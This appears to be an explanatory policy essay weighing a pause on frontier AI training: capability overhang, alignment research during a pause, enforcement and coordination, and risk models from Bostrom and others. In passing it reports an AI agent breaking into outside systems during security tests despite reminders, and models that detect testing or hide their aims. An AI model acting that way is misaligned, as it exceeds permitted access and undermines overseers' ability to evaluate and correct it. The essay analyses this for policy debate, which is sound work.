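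According to the essay, AI development would catch up slowly after a pause, because the pause would reduce investment in chips, research and supporting software, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missed steps would also have to happen one after another. This argument is convincing for a ban that shuts the industry down, but less so for a limit on large training runs, because companies would keep their staff, data centers and income from existing models.

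Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A company that moves chips from research to other uses, for example, can later move them back. They still support Pachocki's proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterward loses more time than the slowdown gained. That is the right test for total harm, and by the figures above, a two-year pause would usually gain more time than it lost unless it came late and ended suddenly.

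Regulators could avoid a sudden end to the pause by raising the limit in stages. Three steps of about fivefold each, roughly what companies normally gain in six months, would cover a 71-fold jump. Regulators would have to base the limit on loss or capability tests, because counting operations doesn't account for better methods. They would also have to resist political pressure to lift the whole limit at once, especially if companies in other countries were catching up.

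### Learning without stronger models

Opponents of a pause also argue that safety research would stall. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, depends on testing ideas on models and revising them based on the results. If the models never change, researchers may run out of useful experiments and fall back on theories that nobody can test. The opponents' main evidence is the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study. Opponents think the theories from that period did little to help with the models that followed.

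Those opponents were writing in 2023, when the strongest model was GPT-4, which they already considered fairly well aligned. Their comparison fits a pause today rather poorly, because researchers would have agents that can work alone for more than a day and still misbehave in ways worth studying. For example, in Anthropic's replays of the Claude Mythos 5 break-in, a reminder to leave outside systems alone worked far less often when it came a few turns earlier. Researchers could work on that problem without a stronger model.

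The same incident also supports the opponents' argument. GPT-4 probably could not have kept up a plan for more than 1,300 actions, so researchers who had only GPT-4 would have had little chance to discover this kind of failure.

In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects the main current ways of checking alignment to work less well on stronger models, which will also be more aware that they are being tested. That is a good reason to stop and develop better checks first, but it also means that a check that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Researchers could build one during a pause, but they could not be sure it worked on stronger models until they had such a model to test.

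A short pause followed by a small step looks better than a long freeze. Suppose that each year researchers learn half of what remains to be learned from existing models. They would learn 75% of it in two years and 94% in four. If methods and chips keep improving at their usual rates, the overhang would grow from 16 months of ordinary progress after two years to 31 months after four. The second two years would add little knowledge but nearly double the jump in capability when development resumes.

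A pause that limited only pretraining would stop less of AI development, because reinforcement learning would keep producing new models to study, as it did with the three Claude Sonnet models that have nearly the same loss. Researchers would lose less during such a pause, but it would also protect the public less.

Building institutions depends less on having stronger models. Governments can hire inspectors and train them using existing models, and companies can agree on common tests. Both would need to do so before a limit like Pachocki's could work. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so simply comparing their loss per piece would make Anthropic look closer to any limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset to fix this. Anthropic's proposal would let independent evaluators see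 the companies' internal work, according to Radar Digital.

The recombinant DNA suspension shows that a pause can produce safety rules quickly. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to carry out the rest, and ended the general suspension. AI companies would find this harder if a pause lasted years. They employ many alignment researchers, and if investors left, they might have to lay off the people who were supposed to use the pause for research.

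## Who stops, who continues and what delay costs

The overhang figures are based on all AI developers stopping and restarting together, but some would probably carry on. People would also keep dying during a moratorium of diseases that stronger AI might have helped to cure. Whether a moratorium reduces total harm depends on both the developers who continue and these deaths.

### Proposals for a halt

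In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. It asked every AI lab to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading lab paused.

In October 2025 the institute organized an appeal for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and "broad scientific consensus" that companies could do so safely. The appeal did not specify who would decide when these conditions were met.

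The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone, published a draft international agreement the next month. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and some research on better methods. GPT-4 probably took about 20 times that many operations. People could keep using existing models.

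Several companies have also promised to pause voluntarily. Under a policy from 2023, Anthropic would have paused training if a model became capable of serious harm before the company had matching safeguards. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set.

| Proposal | What stops | What starts it | What ends it |
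|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | Agreement among labs, or a government order | At least six months pass |
| Superintelligence appeal, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | A legal ban | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | An international agreement | No fixed date |
| Company promises, from 2023 | One company's most dangerous models | A dangerous capability without matching safeguards | The safeguards are ready |

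In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies backed something milder than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for "pacing", or giving companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to check them, without halting training. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

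### When the careful company stops

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. It argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

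Whether a careful company's pause increases total risk depends on how its risk combines with its rivals'. Suppose the careful company's next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 15% chance. If only the first model matters, perhaps because whoever builds it can stop everyone else, the careful company raises the risk from 5% to 15% by letting its rival go first. If each model adds an independent risk, the careful company lowers the total from about 19% to 15% by stopping.

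So Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for a race with a single winner and weaker for accidents that any company's model can cause, such as the break-ins during security tests. A leading company may also push its rivals to go faster. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leader speeds up the field, but thinks it can also pull other companies towards safer practices.

A leader can pause briefly without losing its place. If it is four months ahead and pauses for three, it is still ahead when it restarts, unless its rivals have sped up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this burning a lead, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he finds it relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

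Anthropic has since done this on a small scale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on stronger ones. The value of this cooling-off period depends on what the staff learn about the model during it.

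Critics think Anthropic should do far more. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the dropped promise as evidence. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that the company proposing the slowdown is the one winning the race.

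The critics are right that if every company's promise to stop reserves the right to continue because others might, nobody stops, even if all would prefer a joint halt. But this doesn't show that Anthropic would reduce total harm by stopping alone for a year. Its rivals are only a few months behind, so they would probably overtake it, and the benefit would depend on whether they also stopped.

Governments can leave gaps too. Bostrom warns that a moratorium could push work underground or into less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move it into the military, where it would be less open and more focused on destructive uses. Supporters of a pause fairly reply that these would be failed pauses, but governments would have to choose among the pauses they could enforce.

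### What a joint halt would need

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone together don't yet exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favor a deal like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can check on the other.

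Inspectors would probably start with chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. MIRI's draft would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone cheating would need a much larger cluster.

Better methods would weaken this limit. If they kept cutting the computing power needed to train a given model sixfold a year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations today, more than GPT-4 took. This is presumably why the draft also bans some research.

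Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several rules for slowing AI. If companies may use their chips only to serve customers, inspectors must check that nobody is training or improving a model. If safety research is also allowed, they must check that the research really is about safety, which is difficult because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable.

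Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this. These evaluators could catch a company misusing a declared data center, but they would not find a secret one.

American companies also face a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as possibly the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people at the labs worry about this, and that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance. A government could remove the obstacle by imposing the limit itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that such domestic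 rules may be a good place to start.

But one country can halt alone only until its rival catches up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A longer halt would need China's agreement. China has called the American proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its data centers.

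### Dangers that continue during a pause

Even under a perfectly enforced halt, people could still misuse current models, and nuclear war and engineered pandemics would remain possible.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how such dangers add up. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss) depends only on the current level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is

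*S* = exp(−*R*)

where *R* is the yearly risk added up over all future years. If technology stops at a level where the yearly risk is above zero, *R* grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Humanity can survive in the long run only if later technology makes the world steadily safer. In that case the current danger is a temporary stage, and moving through it faster means less time at risk.

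Suppose the dangerous stage carries a risk of 1% a year and normally lasts 50 years, after which the world is safe. The chance of survival is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. A ten-year standstill during that stage lowers the chance to 55%, while getting through the stage twice as fast raises it to 78%.

This result applies only if all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at their own pace, while faster technology only adds danger. Acceleration then reduces the chance of survival to zero. An AI moratorium that let safety research, vaccine development and diplomacy continue would be closer to this example than to a halt in all technology.

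The simplest model also leaves out the danger of taking each new step, such as training an AI system whose behavior nobody can predict. If each step carries a fixed risk, delaying the step doesn't change that risk, but never taking it avoids the risk. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that faster growth does increase the danger from new steps if that danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

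The model is therefore a good argument against freezing all technology forever, but a much weaker one against pausing one technology for two years to make its next step safer.

### What ten years of delay must achieve

Suppose that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. A ten-year pause would then add about one percentage point to the risk of extinction, so if only survival counts, the pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than that. If superintelligence would not remove the other dangers, humanity would face them with or without a pause, and a smaller cut would be enough.

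The pause has to achieve much more if deaths from disease count. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, mostly disease and old age. That is 620 million in ten years, or roughly 7.5% of everyone alive. If the risk from AI is 10% without a pause, the pause must bring it down to these levels:

| What counts | AI risk after the pause must be below |
|---|---|
| Only humanity's survival | 9.1% |
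| The lives of people alive today, if AI would prevent half of those deaths | 5.6% |
| The lives of people alive today, if AI would prevent all of them | 1.7% |

The last row is too demanding, because even a superintelligence would need time to test treatments and get them to everyone. The table also leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while deaths from disease would not, so anyone who gives future people much weight ends up close to the first row.

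### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Most people alive today will die within several decades, and a successful superintelligence might cure aging.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if a successful launch kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

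The 97% figure is the break-even point for average lifespan, but few people would accept that gamble. Critics have pointed out that, judged by average lifespan, a plan certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would also be worthwhile. Bostrom's later models assume people are more cautious about losing the years they already expect, which lengthens the best delay but does not overturn his main results.

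His second question is how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. In the basic model, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

where *p* is the risk if launched today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

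| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short delay is enough for researchers to finish most of the useful work, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

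These delays are too short because the model assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to only about 0.75% a year, because most people are young and will die decades from now. With the lower rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be a little shorter, since death rates rise as people age, but the basic model still overstates how many people would die during a wait of a few years.

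Bostrom's most useful result is that, in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to quickly develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. In some scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development before the pause. He expects safety research to make moderate progress until companies can build AGI. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them, so he assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown.

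Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. That description fits the early stage of Bostrom's plan but not the late stage. The greater difficulty is practical, because a pause just before launch comes when a company has the most to gain from continuing and a thief would gain most from stealing the model. If the company has raced to that point with rivals close behind, it may have no lead left to use for a pause. Bostrom acknowledges some of these problems and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

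### The case for stopping

The best argument for a halt is that extinction is permanent. If people wait two years and then learn that AI was safe, they will have lost two years of its benefits, including some lives it would have saved, but nobody can correct the mistake of launching a system that kills everyone.

Waiting is especially valuable if it reveals how dangerous a system is. Suppose the risk is either 2% or 50%, with equal probability, and a year of testing would show which. Launching now carries a 26% risk. About 0.75% of people would die during the year of testing, but developers could then launch the system if it is fairly safe and keep working on it if it isn't. Waiting has this benefit only if the tests can distinguish the two levels of risk, even when the model can detect that it is being tested.

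Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh extinction against the economic gains from AI that could replace all human labor. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases a rational person would prefer not to develop such AI at all. Bostrom reaches a very different conclusion, partly because he assumes that success would bring more than a thousand extra years of life.

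Extra time helps only if researchers use it well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangers that matter, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Gan tries to calculate how much. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's estimates, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan then caps the monthly risk at about 1% and lets no stage of development arrive more than a year late.

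The plan he favors puts all of a company's computing power into safety research first, then follows the original development schedule. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

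Those figures depend on how much protection each month of safety research adds, which nobody has measured. Gan starts by assuming that when a company puts all its computing power into safety research, the risk halves every 2.9 months. If research is less than about 57% as productive as that, no plan can meet both limits. Governments would then have to accept either more danger or a longer delay, and a longer delay would let a rival overtake.

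A halt would also give governments time to negotiate and the public time to decide what it wants, though talks can take up the whole pause without producing a deal.

### A moratorium that never ends

Some opponents fear that a temporary AI moratorium would become permanent, and they cite Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium, which did. In 2023 one opponent estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

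An AI moratorium could last for similar reasons. Nobody can prove that a system is safe if it might be hiding its aims. The overhang grows every year, which makes lifting the ban look more dangerous. People who fear for their jobs may also want to keep the ban. Bostrom adds that the officials in charge may always be people who can wait, because they are neither very old nor very sick.

A long ban could also require more and more surveillance. As chips and methods improved, smaller groups could train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor smaller computers. Supporters of a pause reply that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global police state, and that large data centers are no harder to control. This argument is convincing for a ban of a few years but much less so for one of decades.

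Many supporters also want a moratorium with no set end date, lasting until there is broad agreement that continuing is safe. Bostrom thinks competition between countries would probably prevent an endless delay, but that protection disappears if a single international body controls all development. So although wider coverage makes it harder for careless developers to take the lead, it also makes a permanent ban more likely.

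How much the risk of a permanent pause matters again depends on whose lives count. Suppose a two-year pause would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10% but has a 10% chance of never ending. By Bostrom's standard, a permanent halt is almost as bad as a fatal launch, because nobody gets the much longer life. The chance of a good outcome is 80% without the pause and 81% with it (0.9 × 0.9), and deaths during the two years cancel that small gain. A permanent halt does far less harm to humanity's chance of survival than a fatal launch. If the other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, their combined risk would take almost 700 years to reach 50%, and a later generation could lift the ban at any time.

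### Two research moratoria that ended

In July 1974, biologists called for the suspension of particular kinds of recombinant DNA experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into new bacteria. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do. That meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975, so the general suspension lasted about seven months. The new rules matched each kind of experiment to a level of laboratory containment, and American officials relaxed them within several years as evidence of safety accumulated.

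In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked privately funded researchers to stop too. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10, including work on MERS. The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board made recommendations in 2016. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing risky projects before funding them.

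Both suspensions ended because someone was assigned to write the rules that would replace them. The biologists also had a date for their meeting, which may help explain why they finished in seven months while the government took more than three years. Neither suspension settled the argument permanently, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

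An AI moratorium could copy the useful parts of the biologists' moratorium. The law imposing it could name the body that will write the new rules, set a deadline for them, and list the tests a company must pass to resume work. But the biologists were able to continue risky experiments in more secure laboratories. AI developers have no equally trusted form of containment, so the rule-writers might reach their deadline with nothing to replace the ban.

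The law would then have to specify what happens on that date. If the moratorium lapses unless governments renew it, companies may resume before anyone knows how to make their models safe. If it continues until governments agree to lift it, one country that benefits from the delay could prolong it. A compromise would let it lapse after two years but allow a large majority of the participating countries to extend it by six months at a time, with each extension tied to a named piece of unfinished safety work.
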